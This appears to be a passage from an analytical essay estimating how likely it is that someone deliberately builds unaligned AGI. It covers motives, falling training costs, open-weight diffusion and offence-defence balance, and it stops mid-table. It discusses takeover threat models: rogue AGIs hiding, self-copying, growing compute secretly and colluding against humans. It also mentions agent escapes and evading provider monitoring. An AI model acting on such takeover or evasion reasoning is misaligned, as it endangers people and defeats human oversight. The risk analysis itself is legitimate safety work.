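Some groups have had both destructive aims and technical skill. Bostrom points out that Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Aum is the closer parallel to a team of AGI builders. It was a Japanese religious movement whose leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied Armageddon. It had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, plenty of money, and science graduates including a chemist and a virologist.

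Aum's biological programme failed. Members sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin, and later anthrax, without causing any known deaths, and the anthrax turned out to be a harmless vaccine strain. But they killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 with the nerve agent sarin. In March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The sarin was impure, though, and they spread it by piercing plastic bags with umbrella tips. The police arrested Asahara two months later.

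Aum shows that people with money and scientific training can join a movement that expects the end of the world and then try to kill on a large scale, but this is not evidence that they wanted everyone dead. Asahara's followers expected to survive Armageddon, and the group attacked the subway largely to disrupt a police raid. Most members were not involved. Japanese prosecutors charged about 190 people from the group, roughly 2 per cent of its Japanese membership, and many of those charges had nothing to do with the weapons.

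Plans to kill nearly everyone are rarer still. In 1972, two students in Chicago who led a small group called R.I.S.E. grew typhoid and other bacteria. They had hoped to wipe out humanity, but even they meant to spare a few followers to repopulate the planet. Two recruits informed on them, and the plan came nowhere near success.

Dividing these few cases by the world's population would not reliably estimate the motivated fraction, because many people with similar wishes may never have found a method worth trying and so left no trace. AGI might give them one, and an AGI built to fulfil Asahara's prophecy would be just as unaligned as one built by a successionist. But AGI would appeal less to a group like Aum or R.I.S.E. if its members doubted they could make the system spare them.

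### From approval to attempt

Far more people approve of drastic acts than commit them. Teslo cites a poll in which 17 per cent of American voters supported the 2024 killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. That is tens of millions of people, and one person did it. The gap is surely large, though this comparison exaggerates it, because approving of a killing afterwards is easy and nobody else could kill the same man. An estimate of the motivated fraction should therefore multiply the share of capable actors who approve of replacing humanity by the share of that group who would attempt an unaligned build. The second share is lower if many of them agree with Sutton that change should be voluntary, insist on a worthy successor, or have other plans for their lives. It should not include the chance that an attempt fails, which belongs in s, the success probability.

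The following figures are invented to show how widely the result can vary.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors who approve of replacing humanity | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Share of those who would attempt an unaligned build | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Motivated fraction | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of at least one motivated actor among 300 capable ones | 0.03% | 3% | 95% |
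| Capable actors needed for a 95% chance of at least one | about 3 million | about 30,000 | 299 |

The low figure matches Bostrom's plausible minimum for the fraction of people who would destroy a city, but the fraction among capable actors could be zero. The high figure would require that successionism be common among the people who control AGI projects, and that a tenth of those who approve of it act against almost everyone else's wishes. The evidence doesn't rule that out, but known successionists are a small minority, and none of them has announced such a plan.

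If every tenfold range between the low and high figures is equally likely, the chance of at least one motivated actor is 18 per cent with 300 capable actors and 68 per cent with 30,000. Those are also the chances that someone deliberately builds unaligned AGI if every attempt succeeds, and they are lower if some attempts fail.

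## How many people would be able to do it

Whether 300 or 30,000 actors will be able to build an AGI depends on what it takes to build one. AI is quickly getting cheaper, and people who expect a large number usually cite this. But a builder needs more than money, and small groups may benefit less from the savings than large companies do.

### What a builder needs

To build an AGI, a group needs computing power, algorithms, training data, skilled people, enough time, and freedom from anyone who would stop the project. Having more of one doesn't make up for lacking another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 groups could afford the computing power. If one in ten of them could also get the algorithms and data, three in ten of those had a skilled enough team, and one in ten of those could work undisturbed for long enough, 30 groups could build an AGI. A tenfold fall in the price of computing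 might let another 90,000 groups afford it, but if none of them had a skilled enough team, the number able to build an AGI would still be 30.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, stress that training a large model is a difficult engineering problem, so computing power alone doesn't guarantee a powerful system. But AI can now do some of the engineering, so a builder who can get skilled work from an AI system needs fewer skilled people. The evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI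 was doing AI research.

The number of the six requirements that a builder must meet unaided also depends on where they start. Someone who trains a system from scratch must meet all six. Someone who starts with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, benefits from the computing power, algorithms and data that another developer has already paid for. They still need hardware to run the model and the skill to change it. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models, whose developers also release the training data and code. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Without that recipe, people who download a model can alter it but would struggle to repeat its training.

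Modifying an open-weight model produces an AGI only if the model is already an AGI or close to one. If a developer released an AGI's weights, the release could not be undone, and the number of people able to make an unaligned AGI could rise suddenly. If someone stole the weights, the effect would be similar, but fewer people would gain this ability at first.

A customer who misuses access to someone else's AGI needs even less hardware, because the provider runs the system. But the provider keeps the parameters, can watch for suspicious requests, and can close the account. The customer would have to get the system to help create an unaligned AGI without the provider noticing. Avoiding interference is therefore the hardest requirement for the customer, but it is much easier for someone who runs a downloaded model in private.

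### How fast the cost is falling

In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, according to Pilz and colleagues. Computation had become cheaper, and better algorithms needed less of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hardware improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which is slower than most estimates for algorithms.

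*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, then estimates how much less computation it took each year to train a model to a given point on the scale. Its central estimate is a sixfold reduction a year. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how much extra computation helps when the algorithms stay the same, which the researchers could measure in only three families of models. Across those families, the estimates range from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction a year.

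Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three that fall between about threefold and fourfold a year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* measures how quickly later developers match a capability someone has already reached, which is more relevant to the spread of AGI. Its two main calculations give 16-fold and about 60-fold a year, and its overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Rohin Shah, one of Ho's co-authors, objected that the method was unreliable and that newer models may do well partly because developers tune them to the tests. His own forecast for one recent model still implied a fall of nearly 13-fold in a year.

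Followers can move this fast because they know the goal is achievable and can train on the output of the leader's model. Matching an existing AGI may therefore be much cheaper than building the first one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains may come from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, a small builder who knew the best algorithms but lacked the data would miss much of the saving.

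The most recent evidence is *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributed recent gains in capability mostly to algorithmic progress, and said that public estimates of Anthropic's training computation had usually been too high.

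A rich individual could afford that much computation. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a 2021 figure of about 10^17 operations per dollar. If hardware has improved by 1.3 to 1.4 times a year since then, 10^26 operations would now cost roughly $190 million to $270 million. All 2,755 people and families whom Sotos counted as having at least $1 billion could in principle pay that.

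They would still be a long way from having a Claude model. The figure covers only training runs, not salaries or the experiments Anthropic used to learn how to do them. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The word "most" also allows for exceptions, and in a discussion at *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26 operations.

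### A billion-dollar system after five years

Suppose the first AGI costs $1 billion to train, and the computation needed to match it falls sixfold every year. Under these assumptions, the cost would fall by a factor of 6^5, or 7,776, in five years, to about $130,000. A small business could afford that, and so could many individuals.

| Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|
| The sixfold rate lasts for five years | Researchers run out of improvements, or AI speeds them up |
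| Small training runs gain as much as large ones | The best improvements work well only at large scale |
| The builder can use the new algorithms | Companies keep them secret |
| The builder has suitable data | The best data is private or expensive |
| Computation is the whole cost | Staff, experiments and failed runs cost more than the final run |
| Chip prices stay the same | Chips get cheaper, or governments restrict their sale |
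| An AGI is affordable to run once trained | It needs a large data centre to do anything dangerous |

The result depends heavily on the annual rate, because the rate compounds over five years. At threefold a year, the system would still cost about $4.1 million after five years. At 20-fold it would cost $312, and at fiftyfold, the top of Ho's range, $3.20. It is hard to believe that anyone will train an AGI for a few dollars, so if the fastest estimates are right about recent years, the pace probably can't last for five more. Cheaper hardware matters much less. An improvement of 1.3 times a year would reduce the $130,000 to about $35,000.

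The assumption about small training runs is the most doubtful, because some innovations may help large runs far more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers: one innovation might save a small run only about 10 per cent, but make a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this effect in a well-known estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from small models to measure how much each had helped, and added estimates from other research. They could explain gains of less than 100-fold at small scale. Most of the rest appeared to come from changes that help more as training runs grow, above all the move to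 the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the billion-dollar system would still cost over $120 million after five years. That rate is probably too low for someone with $130,000 to spend, because their training run would be far larger than the ones in these experiments. But a sixfold rate measured on large models may be too high for them, and nobody has measured the rate between those scales well enough to choose a figure.

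### Whether small builders catch up

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The *access effect* is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that every actor, including the leaders, gets better performance for the same money. Dangerous capabilities therefore tend to appear first among the largest investors and then spread, while the leaders move on to more capable systems.

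It is less clear whether the leaders' advantage lasts. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compare a developer who spends a fixed $1,000 with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Better chips and algorithms increase the small developer's effective computing power about fourfold a year, while the large developer's grows about 14-fold. The large developer pulls ahead at first, but each further increase in computing power improves a model's predictions of text by less, and both developers' models approach the same limit. On their figures, the gap in prediction quality is widest after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero.

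*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that this conclusion depends on the measure. Small developers eventually catch up on a measure that has a maximum, such as a test score, because the leaders cannot score above 100 per cent. But the leaders may stay ahead forever on a measure with no maximum, such as the length of the longest task an AI can complete. The same ability can look different on the two kinds of measure. A model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time gives barely more correct answers than one that is right 99 per cent of the time, but it makes a tenth as many mistakes.

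The first step of the argument about cheap AGI depends only on the access effect. AGI is a fixed level of capability, so a small group can reach it even if the leaders are far beyond it by then. The leaders' advantage could still greatly affect what happens afterward, if their systems can contain a weaker one.

### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each major open-weight model's release a public proprietary model first achieved the same score on a combined index of tests. The lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. By 3 December, Kimi was the leading open-weight model and was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo, the leading American one, was 177 days behind. Mozilla estimates the usual lag at about 4.4 months, using a measure based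 on the length of tasks models can complete.

If this pattern continued after a company released the first AGI, anyone could download a comparable system within about half a year, much sooner than the five years in the worked example, and they would not have to train anything. Running such a model would take far more hardware than most people own, but a group could rent enough.

Raschka warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the real lag could be longer. Test scores may also make the followers' models look better than they are. The pattern also depends on a few wealthy developers, such as the companies behind Kimi and Ergo, choosing to give their models away. They might stop if their models became dangerous or too valuable, or if a government forbade it. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according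 to Mozilla.

### Bergal's conditions

Bergal's first condition for a world with very many builders of unsafe AGI is that safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI. This seems to hold so far, judging by the escapes of OpenAI's agents in 2026. It matters less to a deliberate builder, who doesn't want a safe system, than to everyone else, who might want one for protection.

Kaplan's disclosure fits fairly well with the condition that progress depends more on software than on computing power, although Anthropic's researchers evidently still need a lot of computing power to find better software. A related condition is that individuals' computing power grows quickly, and that unsafe AGI is a more straightforward extension of existing methods than safe AGI. At a growth rate of 1.3 times a year, the computing power a fixed budget can buy takes almost nine years to increase tenfold,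 so cheaper chips alone would not soon let many people build AGI.

The remaining condition is that organisations can't keep their software secret for long. Companies are trying to do so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before the assessment was published, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. Yet open-weight developers are still only months behind, either because secrets leak or because capable researchers soon rediscover them. This shows that well-funded rivals can keep up, but not that an amateur could.

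### Whether the first few actors would settle matters

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later led the forecast *AI 2027*, told Bergal in a comment that one of the first few capable actors would probably build an AGI. If that AGI was aligned, its owners might use it to prevent dangerous projects, and if it was not, humanity might already have lost. Either way, successionists with $130,000 would be too late to make a difference.

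The acceleration that METR found strengthens this objection. If AI progress runs at twice its earlier speed, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead used to, and further acceleration would make it represent more. The leaders might go from the first AGI to something far more powerful before anyone else had an AGI.

One reply is that progress may be so gradual that nobody gains a decisive lead. The first AGIs might be expensive, slow or unreliable, and change the economy over several years without giving their owners control of the world, while the cost of building AGI kept falling. The short lag between the leading models and open-weight ones supports this reply, because the few developers who could build AGI first might have only months to gain a decisive lead before many others could build it too.

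Another reply is that governments might stop the few from going ahead, but a ban would become harder to enforce if research kept reducing the computation required. Suppose an agreement banned the training of AGI and inspectors watched every site able to carry out 10^26 operations. If the computation required fell sixfold a year, a secret project would need only about 5 × 10^23 operations after three years, and many more sites could do that. A ban that held for a time could therefore lead to the situation Kokotajlo thought unlikely, in which many actors are able to build AGI but none has yet done so. This would happen more slowly if the ban also restrained research. A commenter replying to backslashN similarly concluded from Kaplan's figures that secret projects are easier than the designers of one proposed pause had assumed, so the pause could not last as long.

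Kokotajlo's objection does not depend on the few leading developers handling AGI well. It allows that one of them could cause a catastrophe, probably by accident. The likelihood of that does not affect how many successionists could build unaligned AGI, except by limiting the time they have to do it.

### Combining the estimates

The expected number of deliberate unaligned builds, λ, is the number of capable actors multiplied by the motivated fraction and the success probability. The table covers ten years. All the inputs are invented, and the motivated fractions are those from the previous section. The low number of capable actors represents a world in which only the leading companies and states can build an AGI. The high number represents a world in which somebody has released an AGI's parameters and the hardware is cheap to rent.

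| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Motivated fraction | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Success probability (s) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Expected number of builds (λ) | 0.000001 | 0.03 | 9,000 |
| Chance of at least one build | 1 in a million | 3% | practically 100% |

A λ of 3 is enough for near-certainty. The middle figure is a hundred times smaller than that, and the high figure is 3,000 times larger. Changing one input at a time, while keeping the other two at their middle values, shows where most of this spread comes from.

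| Input changed | λ with its low value | λ with its high value | Chance of a build with its high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | 0.0003 | 30 | practically 100% |
| Motivated fraction | 0.0003 | 3 | 95% |
| Success probability (s) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9% |

The number of capable actors affects the result most because its range is the widest. The motivated fraction comes second, and the success probability hardly matters by comparison. If even an open-weight AGI would leave no more than 100,000 actors capable, the first two inputs would be equally important. With the middle values for motive and success, a build also becomes nearly certain at 100,000 capable actors.

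If every tenfold step within each range is equally likely, and the three inputs are independent, there is about a 23 per cent chance that λ is 3 or more, and the overall chance of at least one build is about 35 per cent. Kokotajlo's objection would lower the overall chance. If there were an even chance that the first few actors determined the outcome while only ten were capable, it would fall to about 18 per cent.

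The number of capable actors could also change faster than the other inputs. An ideology takes years to win followers and a team takes time to become competent, but a developer can publish an AGI's parameters in an afternoon. If motive and success stayed at their middle values, going from ten capable actors to a million would raise the chance of a deliberate build from 0.03 per cent to near-certainty.

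## Whether one unaligned build is enough

Even if someone is certain to build an unaligned AGI on purpose, humanity is lost only if that AGI can overcome everyone who resists it. If AGI has become cheap by then, many other AGIs will already exist, some of them larger and better funded. The fourth step of the argument about cheap AGI assumes that the unaligned AGI would win anyway.

### Easy bombs and easy plagues

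Bostrom calls a technology a Type-1 vulnerability if it is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly devastate civilization with it. The definition assumes his "semi-anarchic default condition", in which police can't reliably stop individuals in advance, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives.

The more destructive a single act is, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilization. Bostrom illustrates this with two imaginary inventions, each of which would take five semi-skilled people a year to make. The first, "moderately easy nukes", is one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably escape destruction, so this might not count as a Type-1 vulnerability, although a group like Aum Shinrikyo would become much more dangerous. The second, "moderately easy bio-doom",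 is a germ that could kill billions after a single release. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years if people could make such a germ this easily.

If one successful act is enough, devastation is near-certain when the expected number of successful acts, λ, is 3. If it takes 100 separate acts, λ has to be about 117 for devastation to be as likely, which means about 39 times as many teams.

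An AGI seems more like a germ than a bomb, because it can copy itself onto any suitable hardware it can reach. But Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that whether a molecule causes a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it. Nielsen concludes that the laws of physics and the available technology alone don't settle whether there are "recipes for ruin", simple and immensely destructive procedures that are almost impossible to govern. Similarly, an AGI that could have overrun the world of 2020 might fail in a world full of other AGIs.

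Bostrom's definition of devastation also includes outcomes short of human extinction. The death of 15 per cent of the world's people would count, as would a drop of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. An AGI that is cheap to build could do that much harm and still leave survivors in control of their future. A vulnerability can also end if protection becomes affordable, so an AGI that could be fatal in the year AGI first becomes cheap might be containable five years later.

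### Why one might be enough

An AGI that escaped onto other people's computers could be very hard to remove. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes an exercise in Washington, based on the forecast *AI 2027*, in which AI experts and current and former officials faced an AI that had openly gone rogue. The players unplugged all the servers but took a few months to lock everything down, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, they largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everybody and find some way to expand its power.

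That was the players' opinion about an imaginary AI, so it is weak evidence about what a real one could do. The players had also switched off every AI that might have opposed the imaginary one, as the post acknowledges. The exercise is therefore better evidence about people hunting a superintelligence without help from other AIs than about an AGI that arrives late, when others already exist.

A hidden AGI could also grow, perhaps by setting up automated factories underground, or eventually away from Earth, and using them to build more computers and design better versions of itself. Suppose it started with a millionth of the world's computing power and doubled its own every month. If everyone else's stayed the same, it would have half the total after 20 months. If everyone else's doubled every two months, it would take 40 months to reach half, and if everyone else's also doubled every month,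 it never would. Its starting size matters less than whether it can grow faster than everyone else without anyone stopping it.

If an attacker can win in one area, and winning there is enough to take over the world, then strong defences everywhere else make no difference. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a 2025 analysis of whether defensive AI could stop an AI capable of taking over the world, calls this the "single domain theorem". The theorem is true almost by definition, but it is harder to know whether any such area exists. The analysis suggests that designing an extraordinarily deadly bioweapon might be one.

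Defenders would also have to obey the law. According to the same analysis, a private security company's AI might have few legal options outside its clients' servers. A police AI could act only after an offence and only within its own country, and a military AI that acted abroad might start a war. The attacker could steal money, break into data centres and hire people under false pretences. But defenders would have advantages too, including legal access to money and staff, public credibility, and help from the authorities.

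The law would matter most if the owner sided with the AI. If an AI escapes by accident, its owner will probably let others shut it down. But a successionist builder might want the AI to take over, believing it would run the world better. Defenders might then have no legal right to interfere with the system until it broke a law, and by then it might have copied itself elsewhere.

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) adds that people might not trust good AGIs enough to let them mount an effective defence. A good AGI that had to ask permission before each step could lose to an out-of-control AGI that acted without it.

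### Why solving alignment might not be enough

Suppose researchers learn how to make AGIs that reliably do what their owners tell them. The owners of the first AGIs could use them to stop anyone else from building one, but they might have to sabotage other countries' projects and then watch the whole world for new ones. That could start a nuclear war, so many owners would not dare to try. AGI therefore spreads, and the more owners there are, the more likely it is that one of them tells an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over.

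AGI owners could be dangerous even if none of them wanted humanity gone. If whoever strikes first is likely to win, an owner who would prefer peace may still strike out of fear that somebody else is about to. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the others, whatever they do, although everyone would be better off if nobody did. Nuclear-armed states have so far avoided destroying one another, but there are only nine of them. A world with a handful of AGI owners might survive for a while in the same way. A standoff among thousands seems much less likely to last. A successionist owner would also have a reason to strike even without fearing anyone.

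This argument is in tension with itself, because if a first strike is likely to succeed, the owners of the earliest AGIs, who had no equals, should have been able to stop the spread. If they couldn't do so with that advantage, a late builder with a cheap AGI should find it even harder to strike successfully.

The argument could still hold for either of two reasons. The early leaders might have been able to stop the spread but chosen not to, because they feared a war or did not want to rule the world. Destroying humanity may also be easier than controlling the world while keeping humanity alive, since an AGI with no interest in people could use plagues or famine, which the early leaders would have rejected. The argument is therefore weakest if the attacker cannot easily cause mass destruction and has to defeat the other AGIs in open competition instead.

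### Why one might not be enough

In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Boaz Barak hopes that aligned AIs can stay ahead of misaligned ones, mainly because he thinks the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others. Today's North Korea, with its army and more than 50 nuclear bombs, might rule the world if it were sent back 200 years, but in the present it is an isolated country that ranks 178th in output per person. Barak thinks that a lone superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed, but that one among many could fail if those working to keep people safe had far more computing power.

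A late builder would be at a great disadvantage. In the earlier example, someone could match a billion-dollar AGI for about $130,000 after five years, but a company that still spent $1 billion could use the same improved algorithms in a training run 7,776 times as large. The cheaper AGI would be as capable as people at most intellectual work, but it might be far less capable than the systems looking for it. In the discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, one commenter similarly replies that misalignment may be tolerable in weaker AIs but not in the most powerful ones.

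Barak also rejects Bostrom's hypothesis that some level of technology would devastate civilization by default. If aligned superintelligences are well ahead, they should discover each dangerous technology first, leaving time to prepare. Barak adds that governments quickly imposed harsh restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, so they may be better at prevention than Bostrom assumed. More intelligence might also help defenders most, since Pearl Harbor and the 11 September attacks succeeded partly because the victims didn't see them coming.

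North Korea is only a partly comforting example. Other countries have contained it without disarming it, and they rely partly on its rulers' wish to stay alive. The same threats might work on an AGI that cared about its own survival, but they might not work on one that cared only about some outcome in the world and expected a copy to carry on after it.

A commenter on Barak's post objected that AI could compress a century of technological progress into about five years. Each lethal invention would be a separate chance for the defence to fail, and some might need more resources than the defenders could assemble in time. The commenter gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth 200 years ago, which people then could not have stopped, even though stopping it was possible in principle. Barak replied that he saw no reason why defence should be infinitely harder than attack, and that the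 aligned systems would need an overwhelming advantage, like the one the United States has over North Korea but not over Russia.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made the comparison of resources more precise with his strategy-stealing assumption, which *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* also discusses. If aligned AIs can use any strategy that unaligned ones can, the outcome depends on how resources are divided between them. Suppose that people with aligned AIs control 99 per cent of the world's resources. They could divide into 99 groups, each as strong as the unaligned AI and each copying its strategy. By symmetry, they should expect to end up with 99 per cent of the influence over the future. They might do better by joining forces to stop the unaligned AI.

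But the aligned side can't copy every strategy. People need air, food and a tolerable climate, so an unaligned AGI could threaten to poison the atmosphere, and the aligned side would have no equivalent threat against a machine. Keeping 99 per cent of the resources also doesn't guarantee that people survive the fight. In the worst case, according to the post, Christiano imagines aligned AIs storing people as uploaded minds until the conflict is over, which most people would not regard as a successful defence.

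### Unaligned AGIs as rivals

An unaligned AGI would have enemies besides humanity. One that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips could not share it indefinitely with one that wanted to fill it with pencils. Even a new version of the same system might have slightly different goals and so be a rival to the old one. Each new AGI therefore gives existing ones a reason to attack before they are ready.

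Suppose an unaligned AGI has a 1 per cent chance of overpowering humanity if it attacks now, and this chance doubles every year. To win, it must also defeat any rival AGIs, all as strong as it is. If it starts alone and the number of AGIs grows by half each year, it does best to wait almost seven years, until it is sure to overpower humanity. It will then be one of about 15 AGIs, so its overall chance of winning is about 7 per cent. But if the number of AGIs doubles each year and its chance against humanity grows by only half, its overall chance falls every year, from 1 per cent now to 0.75 per cent after one year, so it does best to attack immediately, even with a 99 per cent chance of failing.

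If AGI is cheap, there will be many rival AGIs, and a series of premature attacks could warn people. AGIs might also inform on one another, or unite against whichever came closest to victory. But a group of them might agree to overpower humanity together and fight over the result later. Such an alliance would be unstable if one member could gain an advantage by striking first, though it might only need to last a short time.

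Rivalries between AGIs protect people only by accident. A pencil-making AGI would resist a paperclip-making one so that it could keep making pencils, and might release a plague in the process. These rivalries would be a safer defence if most of the powerful AGIs wanted to keep people alive.

### Attack and defence with present-day AI

Nobody has observed AGIs fighting one another, so the evidence comes from weaker systems and a few simulations. The evidence from computer security is mixed. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders, because defenders try to find weaknesses in advance but struggle to predict how attacks will occur. Attackers can also tolerate many failures, and a defender such as a hospital may take a long time to install a patch.

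*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) had AI agents attack and defend live computers in contests against each other. When the defenders had to keep their services running, their success rate did not differ significantly from the attackers' rate of getting in. Multi-stage attacks often didn't finish within the 15 minutes allowed. The paper concludes that an advantage for attackers "is not an inevitability". However, a hidden AGI would have much longer than 15 minutes, and the contests gave both sides similar resources, which neither Barak nor the pessimists expect in a real conflict.

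Defensive tools also have to reach the people who need them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that results favourable to defence assume companies will invest in it. An AGI looking for computers to occupy could ignore the well-defended ones and use those of the organisations slowest to adopt defences. Large AI developers' plans to protect everyone else also depend on their defences reaching those people. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that powerful aligned AI will be needed "to protect against rogue agents in real time", which describes a plan for a defence and is not evidence that one exists.

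Defence looks harder in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that suggests attackers currently have the advantage, and that AI may increase it. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* also rates biology as currently strongly favourable to attackers, but calls its ratings speculative. If biology is the exception among otherwise defensible areas, one unaligned AGI could be enough without being the strongest in the world, as long as it was good enough at biology and found a laboratory or a person willing to make what it designed.

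A 2026 essay, *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, calls it a misconception that there is an offence-defence balance at all. It also notes that people usually make a technology safer by releasing early versions and learning from what goes wrong, but that they can't test alignment by releasing misaligned superintelligences. Defences against such systems are hard to test for much the same reason, so a defence may look sound until the first capable attacker arrives.

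Governments have practiced for this problem less than armies practice for wars. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants playing senior American security officials had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main things they needed to know was who was responsible, because the international response depended on it, and there will be more suspects if many people can build an AGI.

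The most drastic responses could also weaken the defence. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three ways to counter a rogue AI that has spread across the world: high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools. A pulse or a shutdown would disrupt aligned AIs as well as the rogue one, much as the players in Washington disabled their possible allies when they unplugged the servers.

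### The chance that a build gets through

Let q be the chance that a given unaligned build defeats the defences and causes the loss of humanity. The fourth step of the argument always holds if q is 1. Barak hopes that q will be very small. Nobody has measured it, and the figures below are illustrative.

Suppose successionist builders complete 20 unaligned AGIs, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance (q) of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. So the chance of catastrophe is about 18 per cent, even though it is certain that someone deliberately builds an unaligned AGI.

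| q for each build | 1 build | 20 builds | 300 builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 26% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 88% | practically 100% |

The argument's conclusion could be true even if one build were very unlikely to be enough. When builds are numerous and independent, catastrophe becomes near-certain once the expected number of builds (λ) times the chance that any one of them is enough (q) reaches about 3. In the high case of the earlier estimates, λ was 9,000, so a q of one in 3,000 would be sufficient. In the middle case, λ was 0.03, so the chance of catastrophe by this route would be only 3 per cent even if every build were fatal.

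*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives a formula for layered defences that shows where a value of q might come from. If there are n layers, each with a probability p of failing, and N attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

If n independent layers of defence each fail with probability p, they all fail with probability q = p^n. Two layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time give a q of 1 per cent, and a third reduces it to 0.1 per cent. With 20 builds, the third layer cuts the chance of catastrophe from 18 per cent to 2 per cent. But a layer helps only against the attacks it was designed for. If the AGI uses a biological attack and two of the three layers protect only computers, q is 10 per cent and the chance of catastrophe over 20 builds is 88 per cent.

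The outcomes of the builds may also be correlated, as with the fifteen builders who all faced one safeguard. If 20 builders start from the same open-weight model and face the same defences, they may all succeed or all fail. In that case, a q of 1 per cent gives only a 1 per cent overall chance of catastrophe.

A less extreme possibility is that nobody knows how good the defences are. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they stop every build, and a 10 per cent chance that they are weak enough for each build to have a 10 per cent chance of getting through. The average q is still 1 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe from 20 builds is about 9 per cent, half of what it was when the builds were independent. It can't exceed 10 per cent, however many builds there are.

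q also depends on what happens to the AGIs that fail. If q starts at 1 per cent, and defenders destroy each failed AGI and learn enough from it to halve q, the total risk stays below about 2 per cent however many builds follow. If the failed AGIs survive in hiding, they can try again. Twenty of them, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of success every year, would create about a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe within 15 years, even if nobody built another.

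## What follows for strategies that expect AGI to spread

Several plans for surviving AGI assume that it will spread, so somebody must either stop the unsafe builders or make what they build harmless. The expected number of deliberate builds that end in catastrophe is the product of four factors: the number of capable actors, the fraction of them motivated to build unaligned AGI, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the probability (q) that a completed AGI defeats the world's defences.

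Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 capable actors, one in 1,000 is motivated, half of all attempts succeed, and one completed AGI in five gets past the defences. The expected number of catastrophic builds is then one, and the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. Halving any one factor lowers the chance to 39 per cent, and halving all four lowers it to 6 per cent. Achieving the same reduction through a single factor would require cutting it to a sixteenth of its original value.

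| Strategy | Factor it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
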